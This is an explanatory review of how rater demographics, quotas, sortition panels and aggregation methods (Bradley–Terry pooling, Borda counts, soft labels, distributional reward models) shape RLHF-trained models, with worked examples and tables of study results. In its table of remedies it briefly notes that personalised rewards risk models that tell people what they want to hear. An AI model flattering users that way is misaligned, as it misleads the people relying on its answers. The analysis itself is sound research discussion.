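Suppose 500 people from each of two groups rate how offensive a comment is, from 0 to 100. Group A's average is 45 and group B's is 52. This 7-point gap is the same as the gap between White and Black raters in the table. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 25, a made-up but plausible figure.

The difference between the averages is reliable. Its standard error is 25 × √(2/500), or 1.6 points, so the gap is more than four times as large as its likely sampling error. Yet group membership explains very little of the variance:

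R² = 3.5² / (3.5² + 25²) = 12.25 / 637.25 = 1.9 per cent

Each group's average is 3.5 points from the overall average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of B gives a higher score than a randomly chosen member of A only 58 per cent of the time. Knowing a rater's group would reduce the root-mean-square error in predicting individual scores from 25.2 points to 25.0.

Even a large gap between groups leaves most of the variance within them. For the conversation about the lynching tree, race explains about 11 per cent of the variance in Black and White raters' safety ratings, although one group was nearly twice as likely as the other to call the conversation unsafe.

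A low R² also partly reflects noise. If half of the variance within groups A and B came from momentary slips, nothing could predict that half. Group membership would then explain 3.8 per cent of the rest, which is twice as much but still very little.

Demographic make-up can matter for a large dataset even when it barely predicts any one rater's ratings, because developers also care about the pool's average. If the target population is half A and half B, a pool made up only of A will be 3.5 points too low on average, whatever its size. That error is small for a pool of five raters, since chance in who is sampled typically moves their average by about 11 points. But chance moves the average of 10,000 raters by only a quarter of a point, which is much less than the 3.5-point error.

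### What demographic quotas can deliver

A quota can correct an average that is wrong because a group is missing. If the quota is large enough, it also lets the developer find out whether the group differs. The developer would need about 200 raters from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 7-point gap on a single comment. DICES-350 has fewer than 30 raters from any racial group, so it can reveal only large gaps on individual conversations.

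*Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) simulated setting demographic quotas for raters according to the type of harm. It used 50 of the DICES-350 conversations as a pilot to find which demographic group most often flagged each type of harm. For each of the other 300 conversations, it drew only five raters, at least three of them from the group that had flagged that type of harm most often in the pilot.

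A conversation counted as unsafe if at least 10 per cent of the full pool had flagged it, and a five-person panel caught it if any member flagged it. Panels drawn at random from the same diverse pool caught 79.5 per cent of unsafe conversations. The targeted panels caught 83.0 per cent, or about ten more conversations out of 300, with almost no change in false alarms.

The gain is real but easy to overrate, because the 10 per cent rule classed 92 per cent of all conversations as unsafe, leaving few safe ones that a panel could wrongly flag. Adding a sixth rater at random would probably also have caught more unsafe conversations, as would choosing raters who had flagged many conversations in the pilot, whatever their background.

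Quotas can't guarantee a particular range of opinions. A developer could fill a place for an Asian woman with someone from either of the two groups that Homan and colleagues found at opposite ends, and either recruit might differ from her own group's average. One recruit also doesn't speak for everyone who shares her background. If raters are to have authority on behalf of a public, the pool needs enough people from each group to reflect the disagreements within that group.

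### Recruiting for values, expertise or experience

Selecting raters by their values is more direct than selecting them by demographics, which developers usually hope will stand in for values. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which a rater's values or past ratings predicted new ratings better than demographic labels did. But a questionnaire may not be enough to find out what people value. In PRISM, the qualities participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with those they said had guided their choices in conversation. A short set of trial ratings may be more informative than a questionnaire.

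A developer that sees candidates' trial ratings can pick the raters who favor the result it wants. When raters are meant to represent the public, a random draw with demographic quotas is safer, even though demographics predict individual ratings less well than trial ratings do.

Expertise can matter more than any of the average demographic gaps above. In DICES-350, a safety specialist's label differed from the ordinary raters' majority label on 34 per cent of conversations. The specialist said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30 per cent, and the reverse happened on only 4 per cent. These specialists write Google's rating guidelines, so some of the difference may come from knowing the company's rules rather than from better judgement about harm.

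Relevant experience is hard to specify. Homan and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to. A developer that advertised for people "familiar with online abuse" might therefore get more lenient raters than it expected, and would need to ask applicants whether they had been targeted themselves or had mostly seen others targeted.

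## What happens to a model when its raters change

Differences between groups of raters matter to a developer only if they affect the trained model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's side didn't solve the problem. The mismatch may come from the raters, or from opinions that the underlying language model absorbed from its pre-training text. To find out what the raters contribute, researchers have to train models on ratings from different people and keep everything else the same.

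### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how changing raters' gender, politics and ethnicity affects a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform ratings.

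Men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did, a figure that refers to odds. If 40 per cent of women call an answer toxic, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Lowering those odds by 18 per cent gives 0.55, so about 35 per cent of comparable men would call it toxic. Similarly, if 40 per cent of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 49 per cent of Black participants would. If 40 per cent of liberals called it emotionally aware, about 46 per cent of conservatives would.

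Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. The table shows the average differences across the seven models, with both measures converted to a 100-point scale.

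| Contrast | Quality | How the groups rated the same kind of answer | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women saw more toxicity | Women's models 3.4 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives saw more awareness | Liberals' models 5.0 points more aware |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters saw more awareness | White raters' models 4.7 points more aware |

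Training on a group's ratings for one quality had no significant effect on the other quality. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

In all three contrasts, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Harshness alone wouldn't explain this, because DPO learns only which of two answers got the better rating. If conservatives' ratings had all been higher than liberals' by the same amount, both groups would have ranked the answers in the same order, and their models would have been alike. The groups may have ranked some answers differently, or lenient raters may have bunched their ratings near the top of the scale, leaving fewer clear comparisons to learn from.

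The groups also rated partly different answers. Each participant received five answers at random from a set of about 1,760, and the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the researchers drew 690 ratings from White participants at random, about two thirds of the answers in one group's training data would be missing from the other's. Random assignment shouldn't favour either group on average, but all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so any chance difference between the sets affected every model. The models' agreement is good evidence that training on these two sets produces different results, but weaker evidence that new samples of Black and White raters would differ in the same way. The reported p-values, from 0.001 to 0.010, account for variation between models but not for the choice of raters.

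Scores on a general knowledge test suggest how much a single model can vary for reasons unrelated to the raters' views. One model scored 61.4 per cent after training on White raters' feedback and 58.8 per cent after training on Black raters' feedback. Another scored 21.9 and 24.8 per cent, respectively. Gaps of three to five points on one model would therefore mean little, but the gaps in toxicity and emotional awareness were consistent across the models, unlike the knowledge gaps, which went in opposite directions.

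People within each group disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "women's ratings" has therefore learned the average of many conflicting views. The researchers don't report alpha for emotional awareness, the quality they used to compare liberals with conservatives and White with Black raters.

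### Whether a mixed pool would have done better

These results show that changing the raters can change the model, but not that a varied pool produces a better one. Ali and colleagues trained models on the whole pool, but it contained at least twice as many ratings as any single group provided. A fair test of diversity would compare models trained on equal numbers of ratings, such as 690 from Black participants, 690 from White participants, and a mixture of 345 from each. If the mixed model scored halfway between the other two, mixing would only have averaged the two groups' views. If it scored better than both, that would suggest that variety itself had helped.

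Such a test also needs a defensible definition of "better". If less toxicity and more emotional awareness are always improvements, and GPT-4o-mini measures both correctly, then developers should make their rater pools less diverse by hiring only women to rate toxicity and excluding Black and conservative raters from rating emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues conclude instead that developers should regularly audit which groups dominate their data. Their claim that inclusive methods improve safety rests mainly on a separate comparison of ways to handle disagreement.

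The groups disagreed about what counts as emotional awareness, so GPT-4o-mini's scores can't be assumed to be neutral. A model trained by Black raters might write answers that Black readers find considerate but GPT-4o-mini scores poorly. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time, but two experts can't represent the groups. Toxicity scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can avoid toxicity by giving bland, unhelpful answers, and the researchers did not score the trained models for helpfulness.

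Asking new members of each group to compare the two models without knowing which is which could settle much of this. If Black readers preferred the model trained on Black raters' ratings and White readers preferred the other, the groups would want different things. If both groups preferred the same model, the ratings used to train it would have been more useful to both.

### Choosing raters by lottery

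Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested representativeness instead. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members of the public by lottery under rules that make the group resemble the population. The researchers applied it to PRISM, where 1,394 people had supplied usable comparisons and described their backgrounds.

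The first step was to set quotas so that the panel resembled American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, so a category that covers 20 per cent of adults needed between 27 and 31 people. The quotas applied to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

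Many panels can meet the same quotas, so the second step is to give each possible panel a probability. The LEXIMIN algorithm maximizes the smallest chance that any rater has of being chosen, then the second smallest, and so on. Suppose a pool contains one woman and three men, and a panel needs one woman and one man. LEXIMIN gives each of the three possible panels a chance of one third, so the woman is certain to serve and each man has a chance of one third.

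In the third step, the developer trains the model in one of two ways. Hard Panel training draws a single panel and ignores everyone else. Let L be a rater's average DPO loss over all their comparisons, let π be their chance of selection, and let k be the panel size. The two losses are:

Hard Panel loss = (sum of L over the panel's members) / k

Soft Panel loss = (sum of π × L over everyone in the pool) / k

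Both use each rater's average loss, so a rater who made 100 comparisons has no more influence than an equally weighted rater who made ten. In the example, suppose the woman's loss is 0.9 and the men's losses are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The three possible panels have losses of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75, which average 0.7. The Soft Panel loss is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2, which is also 0.7. Sana and colleagues prove that the two are always equal, so Soft Panel training optimizes the average loss over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. It also keeps the data from raters whom a single draw would leave out.

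### How the panel models ranked

The researchers trained three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides using the two panel methods, they trained on the unweighted full pool and on US-Rep, a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

The study compared the models against a "constitution" of 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had produced for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, which gave 15,000 rankings for each model size. A model earned four points for first place, three for second and so on down to zero for last, so the average score is 2.

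| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |

The models ranked in the same order at every model size. In direct comparisons between the largest models, the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8 per cent of the time and the US-Rep model 57.6 per cent of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the full-pool model only 52.0 per cent of the time.

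It is unclear whether larger models gain more from representative raters. Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of panels grows with model size. As models got larger, the Soft Panel's lead over the full pool grew from 0.038 points to 0.045 and then 0.076, and the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep also grew. But the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53, while US-Rep's lead over the full pool shrank from 0.33 to 0.19.

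The full pool contained all 145 panel members and 1,249 other people, so it had a wider range of raters than the panel did. Adding those people made the model worse by a standard that Americans had written, so the result is not evidence in favour of diversity. If representativeness explains the result, a panel matched to Kenya's population might produce a model that scores worse on the American principles and better on a Kenyan set.

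However, only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States, while 27 were in Britain and most of the rest were in other countries. The panel matched Americans in characteristics such as age and religion, but a married Protestant nurse in Leeds need not share the opinions of one in Ohio. US-Rep came from PRISM's American sample, so one might expect it to rank first if closeness to American opinion decided the ranking. The Hard Panel matched more characteristics, which could explain its lead. Sana and colleagues suggest that the fairness of the lottery may also have helped, though they haven't tested this. That explanation is hard to accept for a single panel, because the lottery is fair in the chances it gives people before the draw, and the model learns only from the 145 people drawn, whatever their chances were.

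### Other reasons the smaller panels may have won

The researchers trained every model for the same number of updates, equivalent to two passes through the full dataset. The Hard Panel dataset is a tenth of that size, so its model trained on each comparison about 20 times. The US-Rep model trained on each of its comparisons about 12 times, and the other two models trained on theirs twice. Models with more repetition ranked higher, so repetition could account for much of the ranking.

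Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by stopping the Hard Panel and US-Rep training early, once the parameters had moved about as far as in the full-pool model. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44. But the Hard Panel model had still been trained on each comparison about 12 times. A better control would be a model trained in the same way on ratings from 145 people drawn at random from PRISM, without quotas. If that model did just as well, the quotas would not be the reason for the improvement.

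Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel. A second draw from the same lottery could select people whose comparisons are more or less useful for training. The confidence intervals show how much the scores might change with a different set of rankings, but not with a different panel or a new training run. Training models of three sizes doesn't show how much the draw matters either, if all three learned from the same 145 people.

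Comparing the Soft Panel with the full pool avoids most of these problems, since both models used the full dataset for the same number of updates and neither depended on a draw. It also showed by far the smallest effect, and even that may not come entirely from representativeness. Full-pool training counted every comparison equally, so people who supplied more comparisons had more influence. Soft Panel training removed this advantage and also added demographic weights.

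When two answers differed in length, GPT-5.2 preferred the longer one 53.7 per cent of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably call this a mild preference, but it is further from an even split than the Soft Panel's 52.0 per cent win rate. A small difference in the models' typical answer length could therefore account for part of the Soft Panel's lead. GPT-5.2's five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.78, but no human raters checked whether they matched what Americans would have chosen.

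### Principles from the public and from a developer

The 75 principles come from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). It builds on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model compares answers using written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." These comparisons replace human ratings of harmlessness, but people still rate helpfulness.

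Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not set a quota for race, and they excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. After removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, the researchers had 275 left.

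They chose among these statements by measuring support in two clusters of people who tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the share of the first cluster that agreed multiplied by the share of the second, and the resulting cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 90 per cent of each cluster supports scores 0.81 and passes. One that 95 per cent of the first cluster and 60 per cent of the second support scores 0.57 and fails, even though most people back it.

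This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it makes the principles a poor test of who the raters were. It tends to remove the statements on which groups disagree, which are the ones most likely to distinguish a representative pool from an unrepresentative one. Some of the remaining principles are that answers should be friendly or easy to understand, which people in most countries would want. The Hard Panel model may therefore have ranked first because it wrote better answers in general, rather than because it had learned specifically American values.

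Huang and colleagues used the public's principles to train one model and Anthropic's own principles to train another. They kept everything else identical, including the pre-training data, the human ratings of helpfulness, the prompts and the random seed. This study was more tightly controlled than either of the experiments with different raters, but it varied only the principles, not the raters. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's set put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

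The two models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes, including age, gender and disability. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The improvement presumably came from the content of the principle, which a developer could have written without consulting anyone, although asking the public was a good way to discover it.

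When people compared the two models on harm, the public's model scored 0 and the developer's scored 22, a gap that Huang and colleagues describe as barely significant. With that gap, the higher-scoring model would win about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, so it isn't clear which model did better.

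On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model matched Americans' answers less closely than the developer's model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer surveys as the public does. A developer who measured representativeness by survey answers would therefore conclude that consulting Americans had made the model less representative of them.

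It is also uncertain how closely either model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate it.

### Letting different groups choose a finished model

In the PRISM simulation, Kirk and colleagues had small groups choose a model for everyone else. They varied who was in the groups but did not train any models. Each group was either a representative sample of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, or 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated each draw many times, for Britain and for the United States.

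The comparison covered the full range of outcomes, not only the averages. One kind of group counted as better than another if, for every level of satisfaction, it was at least as likely to choose a model that reached that level. By this standard, representative groups of 100 Americans chose better models for the whole population than groups of 100 American men.

A made-up example shows how 100 White Americans could choose a better model for the whole population than a representative group, but a worse one for non-White people. Suppose three quarters of the population is White. White people rate model X at 72 and model Y at 69 on average, while non-White people rate X at 60 and Y at 66. The population's average is 69 for X and 68.25 for Y. A representative group will often pick Y by chance, because its average ratings for the two models are almost equal. A White group's average ratings differ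 by about three points, so it picks X more reliably. Choosing X over Y raises the population's average rating by less than a point but lowers the average among non-White people by six points.

A developer who wants the highest average rating might therefore prefer the less representative group, while one who cares about the worst-served group would not. The experiment can't determine which goal is right, but it shows that an average can hide which people are served poorly.

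The experiment probably also overstates the advantage of representative groups to some extent. The people who chose the models came from a national sample of about 300, and the researchers seem to have measured satisfaction in that same sample. If so, a representative group of 100 would include about a third of the women whose satisfaction was measured, while a group of men would include none. The women may have been less satisfied with the men's choice partly because their own ratings were left out, rather than because men and women differ in general. The experiment also can't show the effect of training, because each group had to choose one of 21 finished models, whereas training can produce a compromise between several preferences.

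The table sets out what each study changed and what it kept the same.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Group that supplied the ratings (by gender, politics or ethnicity) | Number of ratings within each contrast, training method, seven starting models | Gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points between models; no mixed pool of equal size |
| Sana and colleagues, Soft Panel and full pool | Demographic weights, and whether each rater or each comparison counted equally | Dataset, number of updates, starting model | Soft Panel won 52.0% of comparisons at 8 billion parameters |
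| Sana and colleagues, Hard Panel and full pool | Raters, amount of data, repetition of data and weighting | Number of updates, starting model | Hard Panel won 61.8% at 8 billion parameters; only one panel drawn |
| Huang and colleagues | Source and content of the written principles | Human ratings, pre-training data, prompts, random seed | Less stereotyping with the public's principles; similar ability and helpfulness |
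| Kirk and colleagues | Size and make-up of the group choosing a model | The 21 models, with no training | Larger representative groups mostly chose better, but a White group raised the average at the expense of non-White people |

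## How combining ratings can erase differences

A developer can recruit a varied pool of raters and still train a model that reflects little of their disagreement, because the usual reward model combines everyone's choices into one score per answer. Weighting the raters, as the Soft Panel did, changes how much each person's choices count but still produces a single score.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

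*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American teenagers apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The students who need the grant care about it a great deal.

Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B explains it. Sixty per cent of raters value A over B by 2 units, and 40 per cent value B over A by 4. The average favours B:

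average value of A over B = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

If each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the well-off raters pick A 88.1 per cent of the time and the low-income raters pick it 1.8 per cent of the time. The pooled comparisons favour A:

share of choices for A = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

The reward model therefore scores A about 0.14 higher. The low-income raters lose because the most they can do is choose B nearly every time. If B were worth 8 units to them, the average would favour B by 2, but A would still win 53 per cent of the comparisons. This can happen even when every rater is attentive and the pool exactly matches the chatbot's users.

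Training the language model then exaggerates A's narrow lead. In theory, the best result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.05, a 54 to 46 split among raters produces a model that writes A about 95 per cent of the time and so rarely mentions the grant.

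The case for B assumes that one person's unit is worth as much as another's, which is hard to establish. Developers could accept A's victory if they believe everyone should have an equal vote, but they can't assume that pooled comparisons will lead the model to do the most good on average.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

With more than two answers, pooling doesn't even guarantee that the majority's preferred answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others. Their proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the candidate answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer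 any score.

Suppose there is also an answer C, which mentions the grant but explains it badly. The 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C. The 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, because they prefer even a bad explanation to none. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
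| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so it gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A in the best fit, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Including C changes the winner even though nobody ranks C first. C helps the minority here, but an answer that the majority ranked between A and B and the minority ranked last would have widened A's lead. The developer's choice of candidate answers can therefore decide which group's favourite scores highest.

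B's victory does not show that the Borda count measures how much people care. If the well-off raters cared far more about the difference than the others did, average value would also favour A, but B would still win. In effect, each rater contributes an answer's percentile among the candidates, so a rater who loves an answer counts about as much as one who narrowly ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because training a model to favour the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

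*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure in the table as a known fault of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution about the analogy with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write endless answers, and its answers change during training. The Borda result is therefore exact only in an idealised case.

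Pooling recovers the ranking by average value if the hidden influences scatter every answer's value independently and in the same way, as raters' random mistakes might. It can fail when a group's preferences depend on what an answer says, as they do with the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. Suppose that well-off raters always choose A and low-income raters always choose B. The data show the same 60 to 40 split whether B is worth 4 extra units to the low-income raters or only 1, but B has the higher average value in the first case and A in the second. Adding more raters or more careful ones would not show which case is true.

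The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the well-off raters in the table claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win with 60. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but an organised group in a public consultation might try it.

### One reward model for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that no single reward model can serve groups that disagree. Pooled data reflect the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. A reward model that fits this average must differ from the one that would fit a distinctive group. They derive a minimum for the difference:

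mismatch for a group ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε is how far its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses to compute scores. The minimum is higher for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences. In the two-answer grant example, the pooled model scores A 0.14 higher than the other answer. This gap differs from the well-off raters' gap by 1.86 and from the low-income raters' gap by 4.14.

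Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the formula doesn't show how badly a group will fare in practice. To measure that, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes, trained one reward model on all the ratings, and varied the sizes of the groups. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority in the training data | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
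|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the majority was twice the size of the minority, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Chakraborty and colleagues report that total accuracy, which weights both groups equally, fell from 68.6 per cent with equal groups to 56.8 per cent when the training raters were split 10 to 1. If the test raters had been split the same way, accuracy would have been 68.9 per cent. A developer who checked only average accuracy on raters like its own would therefore miss the model's poor predictions for the minority.

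### What each remedy requires

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more of the raters' disagreement. They differ in how much extra information the developer has to collect.

| Remedy | What changes | What the developer needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Training uses the share of raters who chose each answer | Several raters per comparison | Still one score per answer |
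| Distributional reward model | The model predicts a range of scores for each answer | Ordinary comparisons | Shows that people disagree, but not who |
| Margin regularisation | Training demands a wider score gap when a choice is clear-cut | An estimate of disagreement on each pair | The estimate may be wrong |
| Separate group rewards | Each group gets its own reward model | Many comparisons from each identified rater | The developer must decide how to balance the groups |
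| Personalised rewards | Scores depend on the user | Information about each user | Privacy, and models that tell people what they want to hear |

### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

Suppose seven of ten raters choose A. A majority vote records a win for A and discards the other three choices. A soft label records 0.7 instead. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to A, the loss becomes:

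loss = −[0.7 × ln(p) + 0.3 × ln(1 − p)]

This equals the average loss over the ten separate choices, so soft labels and unaggregated comparisons have the same training effect for that pair. Both preserve the size of the split, which a vote would erase. Neither would change the result in the two-answer grant example, because A would still have 54 per cent of the choices.

Soft labels are expensive because ten ratings of one pair cost as much as one rating each of ten pairs. Xu and colleagues note that major public datasets have either one rater per item or a single consensus label. They also cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per item. Raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

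Ali and colleagues, who also trained models on different demographic groups' ratings, compared five ways to handle disagreement, none of which used soft labels. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, about three per answer. They trained seven models on each version of the data and measured how far the models' toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels per answer | Average fall in toxicity |
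|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | About 3 | 0.242 |
| Average them and round | 1 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1 | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 1, for few answers | 0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. But keeping all ratings also meant keeping about three times as many labels, and they did not compare the methods using equal amounts of data. The unanimous dataset was smaller still, since raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of answers, which would leave roughly 260.

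Averaging used one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping all the ratings, so the amount of data can't fully explain the results. Averaging erases disagreement too, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, as if everyone had chosen 3. The success of averaging suggests that the models benefited from more precise labels, whether or not the data preserved minority views.

Majority voting may also have done badly because it is poorly suited to a five-point scale. If three raters give an answer 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority and the procedure picks one at random. That would explain why voting did little better than keeping one rater's rating. When three raters choose between two options, one option always gets a majority, so the 53 per cent advantage may not hold for ordinary comparisons.

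Ali and colleagues also tested merging points on the rating scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail. The outcome was a single toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini, so none of these results shows whether the models served minority groups better.

### Predicting how much people disagree

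A distributional reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices with:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Suppose the scores for two answers follow bell curves. A safe answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while a divisive one has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary reward model would rank the divisive answer higher because its average is higher. A cautious developer could instead compare the answers at the 1st percentile, where the safe answer scores 0.3 and the divisive one scores −3.5.

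Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, half of which were judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on both halves together, without labels showing which was which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

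The standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs. A distributional model did so in only 13.4 per cent when it scored answers by the lowest 1 per cent of its range. The same model did so in 32.1 per cent when it used its average score, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range. With low-end scoring, it predicted which answers people found more helpful with 66.2 per cent accuracy, against 68.2 per cent for the standard model. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

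Developers can also use a distributional model to detect hidden disagreement. When the model was trained on helpfulness alone, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in estimated scores. The share was 77 per cent for harmlessness alone and fell to 53 per cent when the two were combined. However, the two groups of raters had followed different instructions, and real raters may divide less neatly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreement between human raters in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Ordinary reward models gave similar scores to pairs that raters agreed on and pairs that divided them, while distributional models could identify the divisive answers.

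A cautious developer who avoids every answer that some people dislike may end up with a bland model, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure. Any difference between groups that widens an answer's range also counts against the answer, even if the difference is that a minority strongly likes it. The explanation of the Pell Grant could lose for that reason.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but change how far apart training pushes the scores. They asked Meta's Llama-3 70B to judge each pair of answers ten times, and used the votes to set a margin m:

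m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

loss = −ln[sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of other answer − m)]

A vote of 10 to 0 gives a margin of 1, a vote of 7 to 3 gives 0.4, and an even vote gives 0. Reaching the same loss takes a wider gap between the two answers' scores on a clear-cut pair, so close calls end up with relatively smaller gaps. The human label still determines which answer should score higher.

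To test the method, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to estimate how many out of ten others would prefer each answer. On 106 prompts with several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. The correlation stayed at about 0.80 on 44 prompts with a single correct answer. On 50 examples from two datasets that the reward model had not trained on, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488.

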